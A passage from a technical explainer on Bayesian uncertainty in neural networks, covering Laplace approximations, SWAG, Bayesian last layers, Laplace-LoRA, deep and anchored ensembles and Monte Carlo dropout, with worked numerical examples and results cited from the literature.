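HMC does better in a second paper by the same researchers. *Variational Bayesian Bow tie Neural Networks with Shrinkage* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) proposes a new type of network and compares it with standard ones on six small regression data sets. The standard networks had one hidden layer, with 20 units for the diabetes data and 50 for the rest, and a much less restrictive prior on the noise. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained held-out observations, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

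| Data set | Size | Mean-field VI | Bayes by Backprop | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete slump | 103 | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Yacht resistance | 308 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Diabetes progression | 442 | 47% | 94% | 96% |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Building energy | 768 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 80% | 97% | 94% |

Mean-field VI's coverage is well below 95% on three of the six data sets, while HMC's is close to 95% on all but the smallest, where each test set has only about ten points. Bayes by Backprop also fits independent normal distributions, yet its coverage of the diabetes data is twice mean-field VI's 47%, so the independence assumption can't be the whole cause of that low figure. The two methods also used different software and training settings, which evidently matter a great deal.

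These figures are consistent with the results for sin(10x)x², because the table is about predictive intervals, whereas HMC's narrow intervals in that experiment were credible intervals for the function. A method can cover observations well and still be seriously wrong about the function. In the one-weight model with 99 observations, the predictive interval at x = 1 is ±1.97. A method that reported no uncertainty about the weight would give ±1.96 and cover new observations at almost exactly the intended rate, but its interval for the function would have zero width and would practically never contain the true value.

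Coverage also has to be judged alongside accuracy. On the building energy data, the intervals from VI and HMC both cover 95% of observations, but VI's typical error is 2.27 and HMC's is 0.30, so VI's intervals must be several times as wide.

Random splits are also an easy test, because most held-out points are surrounded by training points. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compared the usual random splits of such regression data with splits that test predictions between separated groups of points. Mean-field VI performed well on the random splits but sometimes failed catastrophically on the others.

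## How can uncertainty be added to a single trained network?

Someone with a trained network can add credible intervals without retraining it. They can keep its weights as the centre of a normal distribution and estimate only the spread around them. The oldest way to do this is the Laplace approximation, which MacKay used for his error bars in 1992. It needs one extra calculation after training, which is difficult mainly because the covariance matrix is large.

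### The Laplace approximation, step by step

Take the loss to be minus the log posterior, which is the usual training loss with weight decay. The approximation has three steps:

1. Train the network to find the MAP estimate ŵ.
2. Measure the curvature of the loss at ŵ. This is C + I/s², where C comes from the data and 1/s² is the prior precision.
3. Invert the curvature to get the covariance, so that the posterior is approximately N(ŵ, (C + I/s²)⁻¹).

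This works because the slope of the loss is zero at ŵ, so near ŵ the loss is roughly a constant plus a quadratic. The exponential of minus a quadratic is a normal density. In the one-weight regression model the loss is exactly quadratic, so the three steps give the exact posterior, N(0.8, 0.2).

The exact curvature of a network can be negative in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Most implementations therefore use the Gauss–Newton approximation,

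C = Σ J(xᵢ)ᵀ Λᵢ J(xᵢ),

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and Λᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For regression Λᵢ is 1/σ², and for a two-class network it is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This formula leaves out the curvature of the network itself, and the result is never negative.

### One weight and three positive labels

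In classification, the posterior has no closed form even with one weight, so it is a real test of the approximation. Suppose the probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), the prior on w is N(0, 1), and there are three observations, all positive and all at x = 1.

The log posterior is 3 log p − w²/2 plus a constant. Its slope, 3(1 − p) − w, is zero at w = 0.88, where p = 0.71. Each of the three observations contributes a curvature of 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.207 and the prior contributes 1, for a total of 1.62. The variance is 1/1.62 = 0.617 and the standard deviation is 0.785.

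The 95% credible interval for the weight runs from −0.66 to 2.42, which gives an interval of 0.34 to 0.92 for the class probability at x = 1. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives 0.35 to 0.93, so the approximation is close here.

At x = 5, far from the data, the MAP weight gives a score of 4.4 and a predicted probability of 0.99. But the standard deviation of the score has also grown fivefold, to 3.9, and the 95% interval for the class probability runs from 0.04 to above 0.9999. To average over the weight, we can use the probit approximation, which replaces the logistic function with a similar curve that has an easy average. For a score with mean m and variance v,

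average probability ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−m/√(1 + πv/8))).

With m = 4.4 and v = 15.4, the prediction falls from 0.99 to 0.84. The exact posterior average is 0.855.

As x grows, the MAP prediction approaches 1, but the averaged prediction levels off at about 0.86 because the score's mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate. The same happens in ReLU networks, whose scores eventually grow linearly in almost every direction away from the data. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Kristiadi and colleagues (2020) with showing that treating only the last layer as Bayesian fixes this kind of overconfidence.

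### What each version stores

The final layer of a typical ImageNet classifier, such as ResNet-50, turns 2,048 features into scores for 1,000 classes. It has 2,048,000 weights, not counting biases, so the covariance matrix of the weights has 4.2 trillion entries. Versions of the Laplace approximation differ mainly in how much of this matrix they keep. The sizes below assume four bytes per number and ignore symmetry, which would halve some of them.

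| Version | What it stores for this layer | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The covariance of every pair of weights | 4.2 trillion | 17 TB |
| Subnetwork | The full covariance of, say, 10,000 chosen weights | 100 million | 400 MB |
| Low-rank | The 30 directions of highest curvature | 61 million | 246 MB |
| Kronecker-factored | One 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix | 5.2 million | 21 MB |
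| Diagonal | One variance per weight | 2.0 million | 8 MB |

A last-layer Laplace approximation applies one of these versions to the final layer and fixes all other weights at their MAP values. In ResNet-50, 23.5 million weights are fixed this way.

The Kronecker-factored version, usually called KFAC, uses the fact that the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight from feature j to class c is the value of feature j times the derivative with respect to the score for class c. The curvature for any pair of weights is therefore a sum over the training examples, in which each example contributes the product of the two weights' features times a factor that depends only on the class scores. KFAC averages the feature products and the class-score factors separately, then multiplies the averages. It also ignores correlations between weights in different layers.

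KFAC averages the squared features and p(1 − p) separately, which gives the wrong curvature when the two are correlated. Suppose a feature is 1 on an example with p(1 − p) = 0.25, and 3 on an example that the network classifies more confidently, with p(1 − p) = 0.05. The true curvature is 1 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.70. The mean squared feature is 5 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.15, so KFAC gives 2 × 5 × 0.15 = 1.5. With a prior precision of 1, the variance should be 0.59, but KFAC gives 0.40.

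### Predicting with a linearised network

Drawing weights from the Laplace approximation and running the network with each draw often gives poor predictions when all the weights are uncertain. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reports that Immer and colleagues traced the problem to an inconsistency. The Gauss–Newton formula is the exact curvature for a network that is linear in its weights, but the draws go through the original, nonlinear network.

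The usual remedy is to use the linear version for predictions too:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ).

The output is then normal, with mean f(x, ŵ) and variance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. In regression, the 95% credible interval follows directly from this mean and variance.

Suppose a network's output is w², where the weight w has a trained value of ŵ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The linearised output has mean 1, the same as the trained network's output, and standard deviation 1. Sampling gives almost the same standard deviation, 1.06, but shifts the mean to 1.25. This shift matters when engineers have already tested a network and are not allowed to change its behaviour. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, give self-driving cars as an example.

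Linearising also takes compute, because calculating J(x) normally requires one backward pass per output. The detector in their study describes each object by nine numbers, including its position, size and velocity, so a scene with 100 objects would need 900 backward passes. They instead approximate the variance by shifting the weights slightly in random directions drawn from the Laplace approximation and measuring how much each output changes. With k directions, this takes k + 1 forward passes, however many objects there are.

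Last-layer methods avoid this problem because the scores are linear in the last layer's weights. The linearised prediction is therefore exact, and the derivatives are the 2,048 features the network has already computed.

### Choosing the prior variance

The width of the intervals depends on the prior variance s². One option is to try several values and keep the one that predicts held-out data best. The Laplace approximation also provides an estimate of p(D), the probability of the training data averaged over the prior, so we can choose s² without held-out data. For d weights,

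log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − ‖ŵ‖²/(2s²) − ½ log |I + s²C|.

The second term favours a large s², which makes the fitted weights less surprising. The third favours a small one, because a wide prior spreads its probability over many weight settings that fit badly. The estimate is highest where

‖ŵ‖² = d s² − (sum of the posterior variances).

In the one-weight regression model, the solution is s² = 0.75. The posterior then has mean 0.75 and variance 0.1875, which satisfies the condition because 0.75² = 0.75 − 0.1875. The credible interval at x = 1 changes from 0.8 ± 0.88 under the original prior to 0.75 ± 0.85.

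The classification example has too little data to choose s² this way. The estimate of p(D) is accurate, at 0.188 compared with the exact 0.190. But all three labels are positive, so the exact p(D) keeps rising towards 1/2 as s² increases, and the method would choose an infinitely wide prior. In a real network, millions of weights share one s², so its value is much better determined, provided the curvature estimate is good.

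The ratio of two such estimates can also be used for prediction. Adding a fourth positive label at x = 1 and refitting gives p(D) ≈ 0.130. Dividing this by the original estimate, 0.188, gives a probability of 0.693 that the next label is positive, and the exact value is 0.692. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) build a regression method on this idea in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*. They add the network's own prediction to the training data, refit, and treat a large change as a sign of uncertainty. This needs no sampling, and a second version also avoids refitting. They report better calibrated predictions than with the classical Laplace approximation.

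### Laplace Redux in 2021

By 2021 the Laplace approximation was much less popular than VI or deep ensembles. Daxberger and colleagues argued that people wrongly believed it to be computationally demanding, hard to implement and inaccurate. They released a PyTorch library for it, and *laplax* (2025) provides one for JAX, another neural network framework.

They compared many combinations of the choices above on small image data sets. Applying the approximation to the last layer of a trained network usually worked better than applying it to all the weights, which tended to underfit. KFAC did much better than the diagonal version. They therefore recommended a last-layer KFAC approximation with Gauss–Newton curvature as the default, with the probit formula for classification.

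This default added almost no training or prediction time, while deep ensembles, VI and a sampling method took two to five times as long as a single network. On CIFAR-10, the default had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared and the same accuracy as the original network.

The Laplace approximation made CIFAR-10 classifiers less confident on images from other data sets, but not much better at distinguishing those images from familiar ones. Average confidence on the unfamiliar images was 76% for the plain network, 69% with the default approximation and 56% with a more elaborate last-layer version. The probability that a familiar image received higher confidence than an unfamiliar one was 92.1% for the plain network, 92.2% for the default and 92.4% for the elaborate version.

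They also used five data sets with realistic changes between training and use, such as tissue slides from new hospitals. The last-layer approximation was better calibrated than the plain network and about as good as temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. Temperature scaling is even simpler but gives no credible interval.

### The same function with different intervals

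Doubling a ReLU unit's input doubles its output, so we can double all the weights into the unit and halve those out of it without changing the network's function. This rescaling does change the intervals from a standard Laplace approximation, because the same prior applies to every weight, whatever its scale.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) derives the effect for a network with output c × max(0, ax). With four observations at x = 1, noise variance 1 and a = c = 1, the paper's formula gives a best prior variance of 2.1. Changing to a = 2 and c = ½ raises it to 4.3, although every prediction stays the same.

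A larger test used one network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, and 20 rescaled copies of it with identical outputs. The prior precisions chosen by marginal likelihood differed by up to a factor of four between copies, and some predicted class probabilities differed by up to 0.26.

This can be fixed by bringing each hidden unit to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the approximation, with the balance chosen by marginal likelihood. All 20 copies then gave the same predictions, and the calibration error fell from an average of 0.068 to 0.039.

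Random rescaling exaggerates the problem, because the true MAP estimate is already balanced. Among weight settings that compute the same function, the Gaussian prior gives the highest density to the one with the smallest sum of squares, and in that setting the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit have equal norms. Training doesn't always reach this balance. On three CIFAR-10 networks that nobody had rescaled, the standard KFAC approximation had an accuracy of 77% but an average confidence of only 53%. Balancing the weights first raised the confidence to 64% and cut the calibration error from 0.248 to 0.130, but the networks were still underconfident.

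Larger image networks usually have batch normalisation, which prevents this adjustment in most layers. Pal and Rai therefore applied the adjustment only around the last layer of three ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. These networks were already nearly balanced, so the adjustment made no real difference to their predictions.

### Choosing a few directions

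Low-rank methods keep all the layers but let the weights vary in only a few directions. *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) uses the 30 directions of highest curvature and also moves the centre of the distribution along a path through weight space where the loss should stay low. Each prediction averages the outputs of 25 sampled networks.

On CIFAR-100, this method had a calibration error of 0.013, compared with 0.096 for the plain network and 0.028 with temperature scaling. A simpler version without the path did almost as well. On ImageNet, temperature scaling was better calibrated than the low-rank method. David also uses held-out data to set the overall spread, so the distribution is not the posterior for a stated prior, and its intervals are not strictly credible intervals.

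In the same experiments, the standard method, a linearised last-layer Laplace approximation with a prior variance chosen by marginal likelihood, had a calibration error of 0.368, nearly four times that of the plain network. When David chose the prior variance on held-out data instead, the best value was so small that the approximation had practically no effect. Pal and Rai also used a last-layer approximation with marginal likelihood on the same data set, but got a calibration error of about 0.03. The randomly rescaled networks in their study became severely underconfident too, so poor scaling may explain some of the difference, but nobody has tested this.

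In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) tested how many directions are necessary by fitting a network with 2,701 weights to 50 noisy points on a sum of two sine waves. They added directions until the 90% intervals contained at least 90% of held-out observations. The standard posterior needed 31 directions, while a modified posterior, which divides the evidence from the data by the number of observations, needed two. With 1,000 training points, the standard posterior needed 43 directions and its predictions became much worse, but the modified one still needed two.

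This comparison is unfair to the standard posterior because intervals for the network's function were judged by how many noisy observations they contained. With d well-determined directions and N observations, the variance of the function averages about σ²d/N. For 50 directions, linearised 95% intervals should therefore contain about 75% of observations when N is 100 and 34% when N is 1,000. Edeling and Coveney found roughly 75% and 40%. Adding the noise variance, as a predictive interval does, would have corrected most of this shortfall. Their modified posterior instead treats noise as uncertainty about the weights, so more data would never narrow its intervals much.

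### SWAG

Stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates the spread of the weights from training instead of from curvature. It continues training a finished network with a high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the region of low loss, and records them at intervals. The average of the recorded weights becomes the centre of a normal distribution. Its covariance is half the sum of a diagonal matrix, which holds each weight's variance over the run, and a low-rank matrix built from the last K recorded deviations from the average.

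With K = 20, SWAG stores 22 numbers per weight, or about 2.3 gigabytes for ResNet-50. In tests by Daxberger and colleagues, SWAG took almost twice as long to train as a single network. Prediction with the recommended 30 samples took more than ten times as long, partly because each sampled network needs new batch normalisation statistics.

The spread of the weights during training depends on the learning rate as well as on the posterior. In the one-weight regression model with observations 0, 0, 2 and 2, gradient descent using one random observation per step settles into a distribution with variance 16η/(10 − 25η), where η is the learning rate. This variance is 0.016 for η = 0.01 and 0.64 for η = 0.2. It matches the true posterior variance, 0.2, only when η is about 0.095. In a real network, nobody knows the matching rate, and a single rate can't match the posterior variance in every direction.

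Moving the weights too little from their trained values gives no benefit. In David's CIFAR-100 tests, a diagonal version of SWAG had a calibration error of 0.096, the same as the network it started from.

### Bayesian last layers

The last-layer Laplace approximation uses features that the network learned without accounting for uncertainty. A variational Bayesian last layer (Harrison et al., 2024) instead trains the features together with a normal distribution N(m, S) over the last layer's weights, by maximising the ELBO.

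In regression, this requires no random draws. If φ is the list of features for an input with observed output y, the average log-likelihood for that observation is

log N(y; mᵀφ, σ²) − φᵀSφ/(2σ²).

The first term is the usual fit at the mean weights, and the second penalises uncertainty about the output. The divergence from a Gaussian prior also has a closed form, so each training step needs one forward and one backward pass and avoids the noisy gradients of Bayes by Backprop. Prediction also takes one pass, which gives the mean mᵀφ and the variance φᵀSφ + σ². In classification, the average has no closed form, but a bound on it does.

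For fixed features, the best N(m, S) in regression is the exact posterior of the last layer, which is again N(0.8, 0.2) in the one-weight model. Now, however, the features adapt as well. The penalty favors features that make the output certain at the training inputs, but it has no direct effect at other inputs. A full covariance for each class would also take a lot of memory, about 17 gigabytes for the ImageNet layer's 1,000 matrices of 2,048 × 2,048.

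### Adapters for language models

In a language model with billions of weights, the low-rank (LoRA) adapter is an obvious candidate for the small part to treat as uncertain. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a KFAC Laplace approximation to the posterior over the adapter's weights after fine-tuning.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original. KFAC still needs a lot of memory, because the adapter matrix that takes the 4,096 inputs has an input factor of 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the original weight matrix. Laplace-LoRA therefore stores a low-rank version of the large factors.

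In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Laplace-LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. On reading comprehension questions from school exams, accuracy was 88.7% with Laplace-LoRA and 89.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. On elementary science questions, it was 86.1% and 87.1% respectively. The loss of about one point is small, but one might have expected almost none, because a linearised prediction keeps the original scores as its mean.

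BLoB and the LoRA version of IVON learn the spread of the adapter's weights during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. This lets them find weights where small changes do less harm, but they don't help with an adapter that is already trained. All these methods treat the original model's billions of weights as certain, so their intervals describe how well the fine-tuning data determine the adapter, not how well the model has learned the subject of a question.

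### Are a few uncertain weights enough?

Sharma and colleagues argue that making every weight uncertain has no proven advantage, although methods that make only some weights uncertain are usually presented as compromises. They prove that a wide enough network with fixed weights and only n random biases can match any continuous distribution of an n-dimensional output as closely as desired.

The proof uses a standard result in probability, that a suitable function of the input x and some independent normal noise can produce a random output with any distribution. A wide network can approximate that function, and the random biases provide the noise. The noise has to enter before the last layer so that later layers can reshape it. If only the last layer is random, with normal weights, the output in regression is always normal.

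The theorem is about which predictive distributions a network can represent. It doesn't imply that training will find one with the right uncertainty where there are no data, or that a network with a few random biases will become less certain there. Sharma and colleagues rely on experiments for that.

One experiment on a small regression problem compared HMC over all the weights of a network with HMC over only the first hidden layer, with the rest fixed at the MAP estimate. Both versions became uncertain in a gap between two groups of data points, and the partial version took about a seventh of the time. With mean-field VI, a network with only a random output layer was far more uncertain in the gap than one in which all the weights were random, even though it had about 1/200 as many random weights.

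They also trained a large image classifier, Wide-ResNet-28-10, applying mean-field VI to different parts of the network. The last two columns show the negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-10 loss | CIFAR-100 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 79.3% | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| All | 94.7% | 77.7% | 0.214 | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.7% | 79.5% | 0.187 | 0.861 |
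| Output layer | 95.6% | 78.9% | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.6% | 79.0% | 0.168 | 0.834 |

Making all the weights random was worse than making none random. Making the weights random in both the last block and the output layer gave the best likelihoods. Making only the output layer random, the most popular choice, gave no improvement over the ordinary network.

Other methods gave similar results. A KFAC Laplace approximation over only the input and output layers had a slightly better likelihood than one over the whole network, which had 900 times as many random weights. SWAG worked better on only the input layer and first block than on all the weights, which took 11 times as much memory.

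These results are strong evidence against using a crude approximation for every weight, but weaker evidence against the full posterior, because the large networks all used approximations known to be poor. The HMC experiments are more relevant to the full posterior, but they used small networks, and in the first one Sharma and colleagues gave the partial network a wider prior to compensate for its fixed weights.

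### What fixed features can hide

In a last-layer method, the variance of an output is φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x), so it depends on the input only through the features φ(x). Two inputs with the same features get the same interval, however different they are. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to keep the information that distinguishes a cat from a fox. If the fox's features look like a cat's, its interval will be as narrow as a cat's.

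With a tanh feature, the credible interval can stay almost the same width far from the data. Suppose the output is w tanh(x) and the four regression observations are at x = 3, where the feature is 0.995. The 95% credible interval there is about ±0.88. At x = 300 the feature is 1.000, so the interval is practically the same. A ReLU feature would keep growing with x, and the interval would widen.

If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, more training data can make overconfidence worse. The data narrow the distribution over those weights until the intervals are tiny wherever an input's features resemble those seen in training, but they never add uncertainty about whether the features themselves are right. Making earlier layers uncertain too allows for the possibility that other features fit the training data equally well but respond differently to a new input.

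The experiments don't show this happening everywhere. In David's tests, the last-layer Laplace approximation with the very poor calibration error was also the best at telling CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers. Its features evidently kept enough information for that task, though house numbers look nothing like most CIFAR-100 classes.

Sharma and colleagues also found that making more weights random did not reliably improve predictions for inputs that fell in a gap in the training data. They sorted several regression data sets by one input variable and held out the middle tenth of each. They then ran HMC on a growing share of the weights, adding the largest weights first. Predictions for the held-out tenth improved at first, then got worse as more weights became random.

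## How do ensembles, dropout and single-pass methods stand in for the posterior?

A Laplace approximation describes the posterior around one trained network. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and uses how much their predictions differ as a measure of uncertainty. This is easy to do and often works well, but the method is defined without reference to a posterior. Dropout and single-pass methods need less compute than an ensemble. Some of them approximate Bayesian inference, while others have no connection to Bayes' rule.

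### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe. For regression, each network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x), and training minimises

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x))

averaged over the training data. Five networks go through this separately, each with its own random initial weights and its own order of training examples. All five use the whole data set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement, but this made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

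The ensemble's mean is the average of the five means. Its variance is

(average of the σ² values) + (variance of the five means).

In regression, the ensemble's predictive variance is the average of its members' noise variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their predicted means (the epistemic part). If five members predict 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, each with noise variance 1, the ensemble predicts 0.8 with variance 1 + 0.02. In classification, the ensemble averages the members' class probabilities.

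An ensemble of M networks takes M training runs, M copies of the weights and M forward passes per prediction, though the networks can be trained and run in parallel. Five copies of ResNet-50 take about 512 megabytes. Accuracy gains also level off as networks are added. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cut the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls ensembles promising but not scalable, because the overhead grows with every member.

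### Intervals from five members

Suppose the means of a five-member ensemble at some input were independent draws from the posterior. There would be an 88% chance (0.975⁵) that none of them fell in the lowest 2.5%. On average, the smallest would fall at the 17th percentile, and the range from smallest to largest would hold only two thirds of the posterior. Five outputs are therefore too few to locate the ends of a 95% credible interval by sorting, which works with thousands of samples.

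The five outputs of a small ensemble have a mean and a standard deviation, but a 95% band also requires an assumption about the shape of their distribution. The usual choice is a normal distribution, which gives a band of the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make the same assumption for new observations, replacing the mixture of five normal distributions with a single one to make quantiles easier to compute.

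The ensemble's standard deviation is a rough estimate. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in infinitely wide networks the sample variance of an ensemble follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than the ensemble has members. With five members, the estimated standard deviation has a 95% chance of being between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true one. If the correct interval is ±0.88, that range corresponds to reported intervals from ±0.31 to ±1.47.

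A band of ±1.96 estimated standard deviations covers about 85% of the distribution, averaged over repeated five-member ensembles. Coverage drops to 82% if the variance formula divides by five, as the one above does, instead of four. With a divisor of four, a multiplier of 3.04 would give 95% coverage. All these figures assume that the members are draws from the right normal distribution, which is disputed.

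### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

In the one-weight model, the loss with weight decay has a single minimum, at 0.8, so every ensemble member ends there, whatever its starting point. The ensemble's credible interval at x = 1 is 0.8 ± 0, whereas the correct one is 0.8 ± 0.88. A deep ensemble's spread comes from training runs that end at different weights, and it leaves out the width of the posterior around each of them.

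Defenders of ensembles start from the fact that real networks have many minima. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that deep ensembles are a form of Bayesian model averaging. Their members reach several distinct regions of good weights, so their average can be closer to the true Bayesian average than one taken within a single region. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that an accurate predictive distribution doesn't require samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation to it. The comparison on CIFAR-10, where ensembles came about as close to HMC as SGLD did, supports this for averaged predictions. It doesn't help much with credible intervals, which are statements about the posterior itself.

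*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes a deep ensemble as replacing the posterior with an average of point masses at local MAP estimates. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) prove that these points are generally weighted incorrectly. Each member ends at a given peak with a probability equal to the share of random starts that lead there. Suppose one peak holds 90% of the posterior probability and another holds 10%, but random starts lead to each equally often. On average, half the members will then end at the minor peak, however many members there are. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

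Wild and colleagues also built two alternatives that do have a theoretical target. One adds noise to each member's training, as Langevin sampling does, so that its weights converge to the posterior if training runs long enough. The other also makes the members repel each other. On eight regression data sets, neither was consistently better than the plain ensemble. The researchers explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima and an ensemble of 20 members. With all three methods, each member settled into the minimum nearest its start, and any added noise only moved it around within that minimum. The theoretical guarantee needs far more training time and members than is practical.

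Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend the opposite view. If we choose, from all possible distributions, a prior that makes the training data most probable, it puts all its mass on weights that maximise the likelihood. These weights all give the data the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged, and an ensemble of networks with such weights is an exact posterior.

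The proof is correct, but it also applies to a point mass on one likelihood-maximising network, which satisfies the same conditions. By this argument, a single trained network with no uncertainty about its weights is just as Bayesian as an ensemble. The prior is also very different from a fixed Gaussian. In the one-weight model, it would be a point mass at 1, the average of the data.

### Training randomness and limited data

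Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to measure the uncertainty an ensemble leaves out. They randomly reweighted the training examples many times, to imitate drawing a new data set, and trained a whole ensemble on each version. They could then split the disagreement between networks, measured by the entropy difference defined earlier, into a part due to the training seed and a part due to the data. The last column of the table follows from their reported ratios.

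| Data set | Data part, relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble's estimate, relative to both parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 11% | 88% |
| ImageNet photographs | 30% | 71% |
| News topics | 37% | 64% |
| Skin lesions | 66% | 51% |

The ordinary ensemble captures the variation due to the random seed but misses the variation due to the training data. The missing part is small for CIFAR-10 but about half the total for the skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. A doctor would most want to know how much uncertainty the data leave when a medical data set is small.

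Jain and Bates treat the two parts together as an estimate of Bayesian uncertainty, based on a theorem that their reweighting method converges to it as the data grow. The theorem assumes that the best-fitting weights are unique and that training finds them. Jain and Bates acknowledge that these assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. If they held, the seed would make no difference and all the uncertainty would come from the data part. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the seed part, which dominates in all four experiments, belongs in a Bayesian interval.

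### Anchored ensembles

An anchored ensemble brings the Gaussian weight prior back in. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, draw a separate list of anchor weights a from the prior for each member. The member then minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + λ Σ (wⱼ − aⱼ)², with λ = σ²/s².

Each ensemble member is trained with ordinary weight decay, except that the penalty pulls each weight toward its own anchor instead of toward zero. The members agree where the data determine the output. Elsewhere they stay near their different anchors, so their predictions keep the spread of the prior.

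We can check this exactly in the one-weight model, with prior N(0, 1), noise variance 1 and four observations at x = 1. A member with anchor a ends at

w = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + a)/5.

The average over anchors is 0.8, which is correct. The variance is 1/25 = 0.04 because only a is random, but it should be 0.2. The 95% interval is therefore 0.8 ± 0.39, which contains only 62% of the posterior probability.

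The missing variance comes from noise in the observations. If each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the data, with a fresh draw from N(0, 1) added to each y, the sum has five independent terms of variance 1, and the variance becomes (1 + 4)/25 = 0.2, exactly the posterior's. Pearce and colleagues credit this version to earlier work motivated by linear regression. They also show that a wider anchor distribution can supply the missing variance. In this example, drawing anchors from N(0, 5) gives 5/25 = 0.2 without any noise in the targets. But choosing the right width requires knowing in advance how tightly the data will determine each weight, which is infeasible in a network.

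They therefore use anchors from the prior and leave the targets alone. In a linear model with equal prior variances, this multiplies the posterior variance in each independent direction by a factor of

posterior variance / prior variance.

The factor is 1 where there are no data, so the interval there is correct. The factor shrinks as data accumulate. With 99 observations at x = 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.10, but the anchored ensemble's is 0.01.

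Mean-field VI makes a different error. In the earlier two-weight example, with all the data at (1, −1), VI cut the variance at (1, 1) from 3.8 to 0.38. Anchoring keeps that variance at 3.8, but its interval at (1, −1) is about ±0.2 instead of about ±0.9. The anchored ensemble's error is more tolerable for someone worried about unfamiliar inputs.

Pearce and colleagues argue that networks have many weights for which the factor is close to 1. Some hidden units are inactive on all the training data, so the data don't constrain their output weights. Other weights can compensate for each other almost perfectly. When they compared anchored ensembles with the infinite-width Gaussian process on Boston house prices, the gap narrowed as they used wider networks and more of them. A small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

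None of these variance formulas, including the one with noisy targets, is exact for a nonlinear network. Pearce and colleagues recommend only five to ten ensemble members, so the tails are still hard to estimate.

### Monte Carlo dropout as variational inference

Dropout is a training technique that sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability p at every step, to stop units from relying too much on each other. People normally switch it off for predictions. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network many times and reading uncertainty from the spread of the outputs. They justified this as a form of variational inference:

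1. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing all the weights that lead out of it. Each step therefore uses weights w = mz, where m is the trained value and z is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. All the weights out of one unit share the same z.
2. The random z turns the trained values m into a distribution q over weights.
3. The training loss with one random set of dropped units is a one-draw estimate of −E_q[log p(D | w)], the first term of the negative ELBO. Bayes by Backprop estimates the same quantity with normal noise.
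4. The remaining term is the divergence of q from the Gaussian prior. A distribution on two points has infinite divergence from a normal one, so the derivation widens each point into a very narrow normal distribution. The divergence is then approximately

Σ (1 − p)m²/(2s²) − (entropy of the dropout pattern) + constant.

For fixed p, the entropy is constant too, so only weight decay remains. Ordinary dropout training with suitable weight decay therefore approximately maximises an ELBO, and anyone with a network trained this way can compute Monte Carlo dropout intervals without retraining it.

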